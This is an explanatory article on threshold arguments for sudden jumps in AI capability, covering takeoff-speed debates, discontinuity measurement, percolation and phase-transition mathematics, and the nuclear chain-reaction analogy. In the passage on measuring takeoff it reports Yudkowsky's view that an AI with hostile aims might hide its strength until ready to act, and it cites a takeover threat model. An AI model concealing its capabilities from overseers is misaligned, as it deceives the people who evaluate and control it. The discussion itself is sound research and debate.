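# Threshold and criticality arguments for sudden jumps in AI capability

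## What a threshold argument claims

According to a threshold argument about artificial intelligence (AI), what AI can do will jump when some gradually changing quantity passes a critical level. Writers have proposed several such quantities: a system's error rate, the coherence of its goals, the generality of its thinking, and the strength of a loop in which AI improves AI. These arguments are all relevant to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An abrupt takeoff would give little warning, so safety methods would have to be ready before anyone could test them on the systems they were meant for. In a gradual takeoff, governments and developers could learn from weaker systems first.

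The idea predates modern machine learning by decades. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and to 1959 work by the statistician Irving John Good. In his best-known statement, from 1965 (reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument includes a critical level, but no reason why ability just below that level should count for little, and no estimate of how long the explosion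 would last.

Much of the later debate is an attempt to supply what Good left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) from Good's paragraph and recasts the question as one about growth rates. He asks how much further ability a mind gains by reinvesting its ability in improving itself. He also expects a break with past trends for a separate reason, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. He thinks the first transformative AI will come about the way the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. They built the first one that could fly at all, rather than enlarging the wings of one that failed.

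Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the main case for gradual change. He argues that for anything engineers can build this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year that was nearly as useful. So AI that transforms the world should arrive after AI that has already changed it a good deal. But he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

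### The general form

In every version of the argument, an input improves gradually, and an output jumps when the input passes a certain value, called the threshold. This happens because the output depends strongly on the input near the threshold and only weakly over most of the input's range. The transition width is how much the input must change to take the output from low to high, say from 10% to 90% success.

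*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) gives the example of boats, whose steady improvement can still produce a sudden change in whether anyone can reach the next island. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a historical case. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aircraft had been improving since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But a non-stop crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aircraft could fly that far, they had also had sixteen years to get faster, and the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range was the input and crossing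 speed was the output. The transition width was close to zero, because an aeroplane with nine-tenths of the required range could not complete the crossing.

Thresholds of this kind can be visible in advance. Grace points out that a ballistic missile, which coasts unpowered for most of its flight, must travel at some 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Anyone who watched rocket speeds climb in the 1950s could have forecast a leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons. Nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI will probably cross critical thresholds. They use the nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or runs away depending on whether each neutron leads to more than one other, to illustrate how a small change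 in an input can have a very large effect. But they concede that no one knows where the thresholds for AI lie, or whether the missing ingredient is memory, abstraction or something nobody has thought of.

That ignorance weakens the best economic reply to threshold arguments. AI Impacts imagines that guns were a hundred times more useful at just over 500 metres a second than at just under. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so the speed of guns would jump while value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well history supports it, though nuclear weapons seem to fit. They brought about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per unit of weight, with no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. But gunmakers would spend the extra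 money only if they knew the threshold was worth reaching, so the reply is much weaker for thresholds that nobody suspects.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked example. A record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new device reaches 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

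$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t = \frac{800-600}{2} - 5 = 95$$

Here *r* is the past rate of progress and Δ*t* is the time since the last record. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It counts a jump as robust when the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

The result depends on judgement about what the trend was. In the 2018 article, AI Impacts used computer chess as an example and saw a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Its fuller study of the same rating list, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years, in 2008, and attributes part of it to the testers' move to faster computers. The choice of trend can make a large difference. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years early against a straight-line or exponential trend in ship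 size, but 11 to 13 years early against the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date.

In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps across all technologies extremely low, and found no argument that convinced it to expect a higher rate for AI. Grace's 2020 update, after a study of 38 trends, is less emphatic. Ten events had each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once in at least one trend. Such jumps occurred in only about 0.1% of years in a given trend but accounted for around 14% of all progress, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. *A prior for technological discontinuities* roughly estimates that 4 technologies in 50 have had a large and robust jump at some point in their history, and suggests that this may be too high.

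The 0.1% figure is the better starting point for estimating whether a particular trend will jump, and it gives a chance of about 1% over the next decade. The 14% figure is better for estimating whether a particular advance, such as the last stretch to human-level research ability, will come as part of a jump. Both figures are probably too high, because AI Impacts mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They also rest on little evidence about AI, since the study covered only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years in either.

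Years are also an awkward unit for a field moving as fast as AI is now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind their time horizon. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

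On a trend with that doubling time, ten years of progress means about 33 doublings, or a factor of ten billion. A model would have to jump from a week's work to something like 200 million years' work to count as even a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' method. Smaller jumps can still matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That lead is tiny compared with a steamship that was 400 years ahead of its trend, but Epoch AI judged that wide access to such models would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster than before.

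### Breaks, speed and outcomes

People who say that AI will "take off suddenly" may mean that progress will break with its trend, that it will be continuous but very fast, or that the eventual difference between AI and humans will be vast. One of these claims can be true without the others. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares continuous but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks but is too steep to ski. It also reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that does not require a discontinuity. He expects it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and he expects significantly superhuman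 AI within another year.

AI progress can lead to a vast change in outcome without a break or any increase in its growth rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about it, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The gap between humans and chimpanzees, often cited in this debate, is more direct evidence of a large difference in outcome than of a break.

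The main participants in the debate accept different combinations of these claims. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tabulates their views as its writers understand them. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky also expects a separate discontinuity around human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

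Differing definitions of slow and fast takeoff have added to the confusion. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any on record.

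*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 200% to 400%. Four years before that year began, AI produced 1/81 of human output, or just over 1%. Over those four years the total went from about 101% to 200%, just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest. The takeoff therefore counts as slow under Christiano's definition, although AI went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, an equally smooth curve would count as fast. The definition classifies takeoffs by their growth rates, so a fast takeoff does not by itself show that anything crossed a threshold.

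Yudkowsky doesn't trust world output as a measure of AI capability. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI with hostile aims might hide its strength until it was ready to act. In either case, capability would grow without a matching rise in output.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue for a conclusion that doesn't depend on the dispute. Their case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, at whatever speed. Neither refuting every threshold argument nor proving that a threshold exists would settle that claim. Thresholds matter to them because, if one may lie ahead, waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything could leave no time to respond.

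### Four tests

Whether a threshold exists and whether crossing it would be sudden are separate questions, and an argument must pass four tests to answer both.

1. What is the input? It should be something that changes gradually and that someone can measure before the crossing. An aeroplane's range qualifies. "Generality" does not until somebody gives it a scale.
2. What is the output? Narrow measures jump more often than broad ones. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in each of 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, against 0.7 in the other 22. A leap on a single AI test is correspondingly weak evidence of a leap in economic value or military power.
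3. How wide is the transition? A real threshold may still have a broad one, with many useful half-successes on the way up.
4. How fast is the input moving? A narrow transition can take decades if the input creeps.

The last two combine into a single estimate. If the transition has width *w* and the input moves at speed *v*, in matching units, the crossing takes a time

$$T = \frac{w}{v}$$

Suppose success on some kind of work rises from 10% to 90% while the input doubles three times. If the input doubles every four months, the crossing takes a year. If it doubles every four years, the crossing takes twelve years, and most people would call the change gradual even though the threshold is the same. The formula assumes that the input grows at a steady rate. Where the output feeds back into the input, as when AI speeds up the research that improves AI, *v* rises during the crossing, so an estimate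 based on the starting speed is too long.

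## How a gradual change can produce an abrupt one

How abruptly an output changes depends on how it relates to the input. An input that changes smoothly can produce a steep curve, a sharp corner or a true jump in the output.

### A steep response curve

Many success rates follow a logistic function, an S-shaped curve with the formula

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_0)/s}}$$

Here *P* is the chance of success, *x* is the input, *x*₀ is the input at which the chance of success reaches 50%, and *s* sets the width of the transition. The chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the input increases by 2 ln 9 × *s*, or about 4.4*s*, so halving *s* halves the width. Changing *x*₀ moves the threshold without making the transition any sharper. In a contest between two players, *s* grows with the role of luck. If the better player always won, *s* would be zero and the curve would be a step.

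For inputs that grow by multiplication, such as computing power, a close relative of the logistic is more convenient. The Hill function is

$$f(x) = \frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

The output reaches half its maximum at *x* = *h*, and the exponent *p* sets the steepness. Raising the output from 10% to 90% of its maximum requires multiplying the input by 81^(1/*p*), which is 81 if *p* is 1, 3 if *p* is 4, and 1.7 if *p* is 8.

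High exponents can arise when an output needs several ingredients at once. Suppose it needs four, and the supply of each is proportional to *x*. Doubling a small *x* then multiplies the output by sixteen. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human intelligence may have had a threshold of this sort, where many factors each had to be good enough before the whole worked. Long tasks in which every step must go right are sensitive to the error rate for a similar reason.

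### Links and clusters

A random graph is a set of nodes with links placed at random between pairs of them. Let *c* be the average number of links per node. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1960 that the structure of such a network changes at *c* = 1, and *Introduction to graphs* gives a short argument for why. A typical node has about *c* neighbours, each of which leads to about *c* more, so there are about *c*^*k* nodes at a distance of *k* links. If *c* is below 1, these numbers shrink with distance and the cluster of nodes connected to the first one soon ends. If *c* is above 1, they grow, as neutrons do in a nuclear chain reaction, and the cluster may spread through much of the network.

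The share *S* of nodes in the largest cluster follows from one equation. A node lies outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, and the chance of that is e^(−*cS*). So

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

Up to *c* = 1, the only solution is zero. In a network of a million nodes with *c* = 0.5, the largest cluster has no more than a few dozen nodes. Above the threshold, the largest cluster's share of the nodes, *S*, is about 18% at *c* = 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. Just above *c* = 1, *S* is approximately 2(*c* − 1), so its graph has a kink there but no jump. An exact threshold can also have a gradual transition. Here *S* passes 10% at *c* = 1.05 and 90% only at *c* = 2.56, by which time the number of links has more than doubled.

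A stricter requirement gives a true jump in the same network. The 3-core is the largest group in which every member has at least three links to other members. Let β be the average number of links from a node to neighbours that are well enough connected to support it. A neighbour qualifies if it has at least two further supporting links of its own, which gives

$$\beta = c\,\left[1 - e^{-\beta}(1 + \beta)\right]$$

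For small β the right-hand side is roughly *c*β²/2, which is less than β, so a tiny core cannot support itself and no core can grow gradually from nothing. When *c* reaches about 3.35, a second solution appears at β ≈ 1.8, and a core with about 27% of all nodes appears at once. The largest cluster already holds 96% of the nodes by then, and its share keeps growing smoothly through this point. The jump is larger when members need more links. *Revealing the phase transition behaviors of k-core percolation in random networks* (2017) reports simulations in which it settled at about 44% for four links and 54% for five as the networks grew.

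The missing factors that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could resemble either case. If each new skill simply connects to the rest, ability might grow like the largest cluster. If skills are useless until several others support them, ability might jump like the 3-core. Their supplement gives no evidence for one structure over the other. Even a jump may not complete the change. The 3-core, for example, does not reach 90% of the nodes until *c* is about 5.5.

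### Two stable states

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes shallow lakes that stay clear as nutrients build up, then suddenly turn murky and lose most of their underwater plants. Plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets plants grow, so the clear state sustains itself. In a murky lake, fish stir up sediment and eat the small animals that graze on algae, which keeps the lake murky. To restore the lake, nutrients often have to fall substantially below the level at which it collapsed. This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis.

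Scheffer and colleagues capture it with a minimal model:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

For a lake, *x* is the amount of nutrients suspended in algae, *a* is the inflow of nutrients, and *b* is the rate at which they leave. The last term is recycling within the lake, which follows a Hill function. Two stable states can exist only if, at some value of *x*, a small increase in *x* raises recycling more than it raises losses.

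When *b*, *r* and *h* are all 1 and *p* = 2, recycling never responds strongly enough to cause a jump, and *x* rises smoothly with the inflow *a*. When *p* = 8, *x* rises gradually to 0.77 as *a* increases to 0.66. The low state disappears at that inflow, called a fold point, and *x* climbs to 1.64 with no further increase in *a*. If the inflow then declines, *x* stays high until *a* has fallen to 0.39. A feedback loop therefore does not guarantee a jump, and deep lakes may respond smoothly where shallow ones do not.

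Hysteresis requires a process that carries its state forward, so AI training runs that each start from scratch cannot show it, however steeply results improve with computing power. A research programme in which AI systems help build their successors could show it in principle, because cutting back the original human effort would not undo the progress already made.

Before the fold, a lake shows little sign of the coming change, and Scheffer and colleagues regard early warnings as difficult to obtain. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that a system's response to random disturbances gives some information about how stable its present state is. Using this information requires repeated measurements of the right quantity, and nobody has identified such a quantity for general intelligence.

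### Phase transitions in finite systems

Physicists sort abrupt collective changes into two kinds. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) defines a first-order phase transition as one in which a basic quantity, such as density, jumps. In a continuous phase transition, something still changes suddenly, but the basic quantity does not jump. A magnet can show both. At low temperature, reversing a weak outside field makes the magnetisation flip at once, which is a first-order transition. With no outside field, warming the magnet makes its magnetisation shrink steadily to zero at a critical temperature, which is a continuous transition. The largest cluster in a random graph changes continuously, like the magnetisation of the warming magnet, while the 3-core jumps.

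Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition of either kind. Kadanoff (2010) explains why in *Theories of Matter*. In statistical physics, a material's properties follow from the logarithm of a sum, with one exponential term for each possible arrangement of its parts. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them is smooth, and so is its logarithm. Only an infinite sum can produce a break or corner. Physicists were still arguing about this in 1937, when the chairman of a meeting put the question to a vote. Kadanoff's general rule is that a sharp transition needs some infinity in the system, usually its size.

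Large systems come very close to a perfectly sharp transition. A drop of water contains so many molecules that nobody could detect the rounding. In a random graph with *n* nodes, the blurred region around *c* = 1 has a width of about *n*^(−1/3), according to Nachmias and Peres in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*. That is 0.1 for a thousand nodes and 0.01 for a million. Inside this region, the size of the largest cluster varies a good deal between random graphs with the same *c*.

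Anyone who calls a change in AI a phase transition should therefore be able to name the interacting parts and say roughly how many there are. If the nodes are a dozen broad skills, the same formula gives a blurred region about 0.4 wide, which is too wide for a sharp threshold. With billions of artificial neurons, the blurring could be negligible. This blurring doesn't affect thresholds that don't depend on collective behaviour, such as the range a single aeroplane needs to cross the Atlantic.

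Finite systems can also make a continuous transition look like a jump. In 2009 Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer studied a network that grows by picking two random links at each step and adding the one that would join clusters with the smaller product of sizes. This delays the giant cluster, which then appears very fast. Their simulations suggested that in a network of *n* nodes, the largest cluster grows from at most √*n* nodes to at least *n*/2 while the network gains no more than 2*n*^(2/3) links. With a million nodes, the cluster would grow from a thousand nodes to half a million as the network gains at most 20,000 links. The researchers took this as conclusive numerical evidence of a jump.

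Explosive percolation was first taken for a discontinuous jump, but it is continuous. da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, analysed a rule similar to the original and found that the largest cluster grows as the distance past the threshold raised to the power 0.0555. This exponent is so small that going a million times closer to the threshold only cuts the cluster by about half. Their analysis assumed continuity, but Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, then proved it for every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random options. Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues (2014), in *Explosive Percolation*, review the episode and attribute the confusion to the sharpness of the transition. In a network of a million nodes, the change would still look abrupt, because half the network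 would join up within the addition of 20,000 links.

### Yes-or-no properties

Thresholds are especially common when the output is a yes-or-no answer. A property of a graph is monotone if adding links can never destroy it. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, proved that all such properties have a narrow threshold in large random graphs. As the chance of a link between any two nodes rises, the probability that the graph has the property goes from near zero to near one within a narrow interval. The width of that interval is at most a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the bound halves between a thousand nodes and a million. *Discrete mathematics*, a survey of the field, gives a later bound that shrinks almost as fast as the inverse square of the logarithm.

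Measuring a gradual change against a threshold can produce an abrupt one. The largest cluster's share of the nodes rises smoothly past 50% at *c* = 1.386. But in a network of a million nodes, the probability that the cluster holds at least half of them goes from 10% to 90% while *c* rises by only about 0.005. A pass mark on an AI test can likewise turn a steady rise in the score into a sudden change from fail to pass.

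The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it measures width in absolute terms. In a sparse network of a million nodes, the chance that any two nodes are linked is about one in a million, so almost any transition looks narrow. Mathematicians often ask instead whether the width is small relative to the threshold value. *Combinatorial theorems in sparse random sets* (2010) summarises a result of Friedgut's: roughly, properties that depend on the whole network are sharp in this relative sense, and properties that depend on a small part of it are not. For example, being connected, with a path between every pair of nodes, is a sharp property, but containing a triangle is not, because the chance of finding one rises from 10% to 90% as *c* goes from 0.86 to 2.40, however large the network is.

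The proof also relies on symmetry, meaning that no link matters more than any other. Without symmetry, the result can fail completely. For example, the chance that two particular nodes are directly linked is the same as the chance of any other link, so the transition doesn't narrow as the network grows. An AI system held back by one weak component would be closer to this case, so the theorem gives no general reason to expect sharp thresholds in AI.

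### How the choice of scale matters

Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the units. For example, the Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, converts directly into odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, ignoring draws. A chess program might start 800 points behind a champion and gain 100 points a year.

The system's Elo rating rises linearly for sixteen years, with no threshold. Its odds of winning rise from 0.01 to 100, multiplying by 1.78 each year, so about half of the total increase comes in the last fourteen months. Its probability of winning follows a logistic curve and rises from 10% to 90% over 7.6 years in the middle of the period.

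The choice of measure also affects how large a discontinuity appears. Suppose the program draws level with the champion and then gains 200 Elo points overnight. At the previous year's rate of progress, that jump equals 2 years of gains in Elo, about 1.9 years in the chance of winning, and nearly 5 years in the odds of winning. All three figures are correct. Someone betting on a single game cares most about the chance of winning, while a researcher tracking steady improvement may prefer Elo.

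A true jump is more robust to a change of units. When the 3-core goes from nothing to 27% of the network, any continuous change of units that keeps different values distinct will leave a gap, though it may make the gap look small.

### From width to calendar time

The table divides width by speed for the examples above, with an input that doubles every year.

| Output going from 10% to 90% | Growth in the input | Time |
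|---|---|---|
| Hill function with exponent 1 | 81 times | 6.3 years |
| Hill function with exponent 8 | 1.7 times | 9.5 months |
| Chance that a random graph contains a triangle | 2.8 times | 18 months |
| Share of nodes in the largest cluster | 2.4 times | 15 months |
| Chance that a million-node network is connected | 1.24 times | 4 months |
| Chance that the largest cluster holds half of a million nodes | 1.004 times | 2 days |

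The fourth and last rows describe the same cluster as the network gains links at the same rate. The change in the fourth row takes over a year and the change in the last row takes two days, because the fourth row's output is a share and the last row's is a yes-or-no answer.

Dividing width by speed gives a crossing time of zero for a true jump, which is too short because a system needs time to respond. In the lake model, raising the inflow to 0.67, just past the fold point at 0.66, takes *x* most of the way to its new level in about 16 units of time, most of which it spends near the old state. One unit is roughly how long nutrients stay in the lake without recycling. Raising the inflow to 0.76 cuts the time to between 4 and 5 units. A brief overshoot may have no lasting effect. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes systems that pass a fold point and still return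 to their old state because the input comes back before they have had time to escape. So a crossing cannot be much faster than the slower of the input and the system's own response.

For AI that improves AI, the response time depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that if the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. That would require the generation time to shrink toward zero.

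## The nuclear chain reaction as a model

The nuclear chain reaction is the best-understood feedback loop with a threshold, and writers have compared minds and machines to it since 1950. The threshold is exact, but how sudden the crossing seems to people nearby depends mainly on the generation time. The builders of the first reactor approached the threshold slowly and broke for lunch before reaching it.

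### Fission and the multiplication factor

In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that uranium atoms had split, or fissioned, each releasing about 200 million electronvolts of energy, whereas a chemical reaction typically releases a few electronvolts per molecule. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), experiments published in 1939 showed that a splitting atom also gives off neutrons. Those neutrons can split more atoms, unless they escape through the surface of the material or impurities absorb them first.

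The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If a reaction starts with *N*₀ neutrons, then after *n* generations it has

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised *k* by stacking layers of graphite and uranium into what they called a pile, because a neutron in a bigger pile has more chances to hit uranium before it escapes. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives a *k* of 1.067 for an endless block of the pile's best material and 1.039 for most of the rest. In the real pile, which was about seven metres across, the escape of neutrons reduced *k* to 1.0006.

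The table follows 100 neutrons on either side of the threshold.

| Generations | Neutrons at *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons at *k* = 1.001 | Time at 0.00005 seconds a generation | Time at a month a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 111 | 0.005 seconds | 8 years |
| 300 | 74 | 135 | 0.015 seconds | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 37 | 272 | 0.05 seconds | 83 years |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.2 million | 0.5 seconds | 833 years |

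After a hundred generations the two reactions differ by about a fifth, and after three hundred by less than a factor of two. Eventually one has died out and the other has grown more than twenty-thousandfold. If each generation lasts 0.00005 seconds, this happens within half a second and looks like an explosion. If each lasts a month, it takes centuries, although the threshold and both values of *k* are the same.

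If τ is the generation time, the time a growing reaction takes to double is

$$T_2 = \tau\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln k}$$

A chain reaction takes about 693 generations to double at *k* = 1.001 and one generation at *k* = 2. A process with long generations can still grow quickly if *k* is well above 1, but just past the threshold it grows quickly only if its generations are very short.

### Why the first reactor was slow

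A worked example in *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training text for reactor staff, gives prompt neutrons, which come straight from fission, a generation time of about 0.00005 seconds. No operator could react on that timescale. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, as the fragments of split atoms decay, and their generation time averages 12.5 seconds. They raise the overall average to 0.0813 seconds. At *k* = 1.001, this increases the time the reaction takes to double from 0.03 seconds to nearly a minute.

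In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that Fermi's pile had a *k* of only 0.9946 on prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction would have died out without delayed neutrons. With them, Fermi found, the reaction doubled about every minute. Yudkowsky estimates that if *k* had been 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Twenty doublings, an increase of about a millionfold, take twenty minutes at the first rate and two seconds at the second.

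A reactor therefore has a second critical level, called prompt critical, slightly above the first, at which prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. The growth rate changes smoothly on both sides of this level, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) describes no break in behaviour there. In one of its examples, the power of a reactor with *k* = 1.0025 takes 18 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. Raising *k* by another 0.5 percent would take that reactor past prompt critical, where power can rise by several thousand percent in under a second. The growth rate also passes smoothly through zero at *k* = 1. When Fermi's control rod was one centimetre from the critical position, the pile took about four hours to respond.

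### Warning signs below the threshold

A pile below the threshold is not inert. Uranium constantly emits a few neutrons of its own accord, and each starts a short chain. If *S* new neutrons enter in every generation, the total settles at

$$N = S\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

The pile thus multiplies its source by 10 at *k* = 0.9, by 100 at 0.99 and by 1,000 at 0.999. Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the neutron count. The count also takes longer to settle as *k* rises, and at 0.999 it needs about 2,300 generations to get 90% of the way to its final level.

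The neutron count becomes infinite at the threshold, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Its inverse falls to zero there, so it is easier to use for forecasting. Fermi's team used a version of this method. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. If *k* had been exactly 1 in an infinitely large block of the material, the foil's activity would have grown with the square of the pile's radius. Fermi therefore divided the squared radius by the activity and checked whether the ratio fell as the pile grew. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, a trend that would reach zero at about layer 56.

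The early readings gave a less accurate forecast. A straight line through the figures for layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, seven layers too early, which is an error on the safe side. A line through the figures for layers 47 and 51 reaches zero at layer 55. Before the pile was half built, the readings also showed that it would become critical at a smaller size than its designers had expected.

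Well before the pile reached layer 56, the team slid in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and took them out once a day to check how close the pile was to criticality. They stopped building at layer 57. On 2 December 1942, George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. After each step, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon, Fermi asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, to a power of about half a watt, before Fermi had the reaction stopped.

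This warning came several layers ahead but gave the team little time. A photograph in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* shows them at about layer 29 on 24 November, and they laid the last layer on 1 December, so they were adding about four a day. The reading at layer 51 came little more than a day before the pile reached critical size. That was enough time because the team could stop laying bricks at any point, had already tested thirty smaller piles, and knew what to plot. The foil at layer 51 gave 4,400 counts a minute, which by itself did not show that the pile would reach critical size at layer 56.

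### From piles to minds

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compares an idea presented to a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing then asks whether a machine could be made supercritical. In this comparison, ideas multiply inside a mind whose design stays fixed, as neutrons multiply inside a fixed arrangement of uranium, so the machine does not improve itself.

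Yudkowsky had already used the pile as an analogy in essays of the 2000s. In the 2013 paper, he changed the analogy so that the neutrons stand for improvements in cognitive ability and *k* is the return on reinvesting them. He sets out three possible cases.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose, for example, that *w* units of mental work spent on self-improvement return only log *w* units. A million units then return about 14, and reinvesting those 14 raises the return by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even counting only prompt returns, which an AI can collect quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software or taking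 over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Much of the argument depends on the reaction being "prompt". Combustion and explosion differ in generation time as well as in the size of *k*, and Fermi's pile shows how much a delay can matter even when it affects fewer than one neutron in a hundred. The comparison with uranium cannot show whether AI development has delays that work in the same way, because that depends on how laboratories and factories operate.

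Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, but using the pile as a simple process to think about before a harder one. He argues that Fermi could predict when the pile would cross the threshold because he understood neutrons. Someone who merely extrapolated from the pile's past behavior, or kept adding bricks to see what would happen, could have caused a disaster in the middle of Chicago. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that crossing the threshold requires no new kind of event. The neutrons in a runaway reaction are the same as those in a dying one, so an AI would not need a new ingredient to pass a similar threshold.

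### Mediocre and great self-improvers

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that AI will go through a stage of being moderately good at improving itself before it becomes very good at it. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky replied that simple models of feedback don't behave that way. Between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001, he wrote, "there is a very huge gap in output behavior." He accepted that a mediocre self-improver will come first, but expected a very good one to follow a month later, or perhaps an hour. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile had likewise existed one hour before the critical one.

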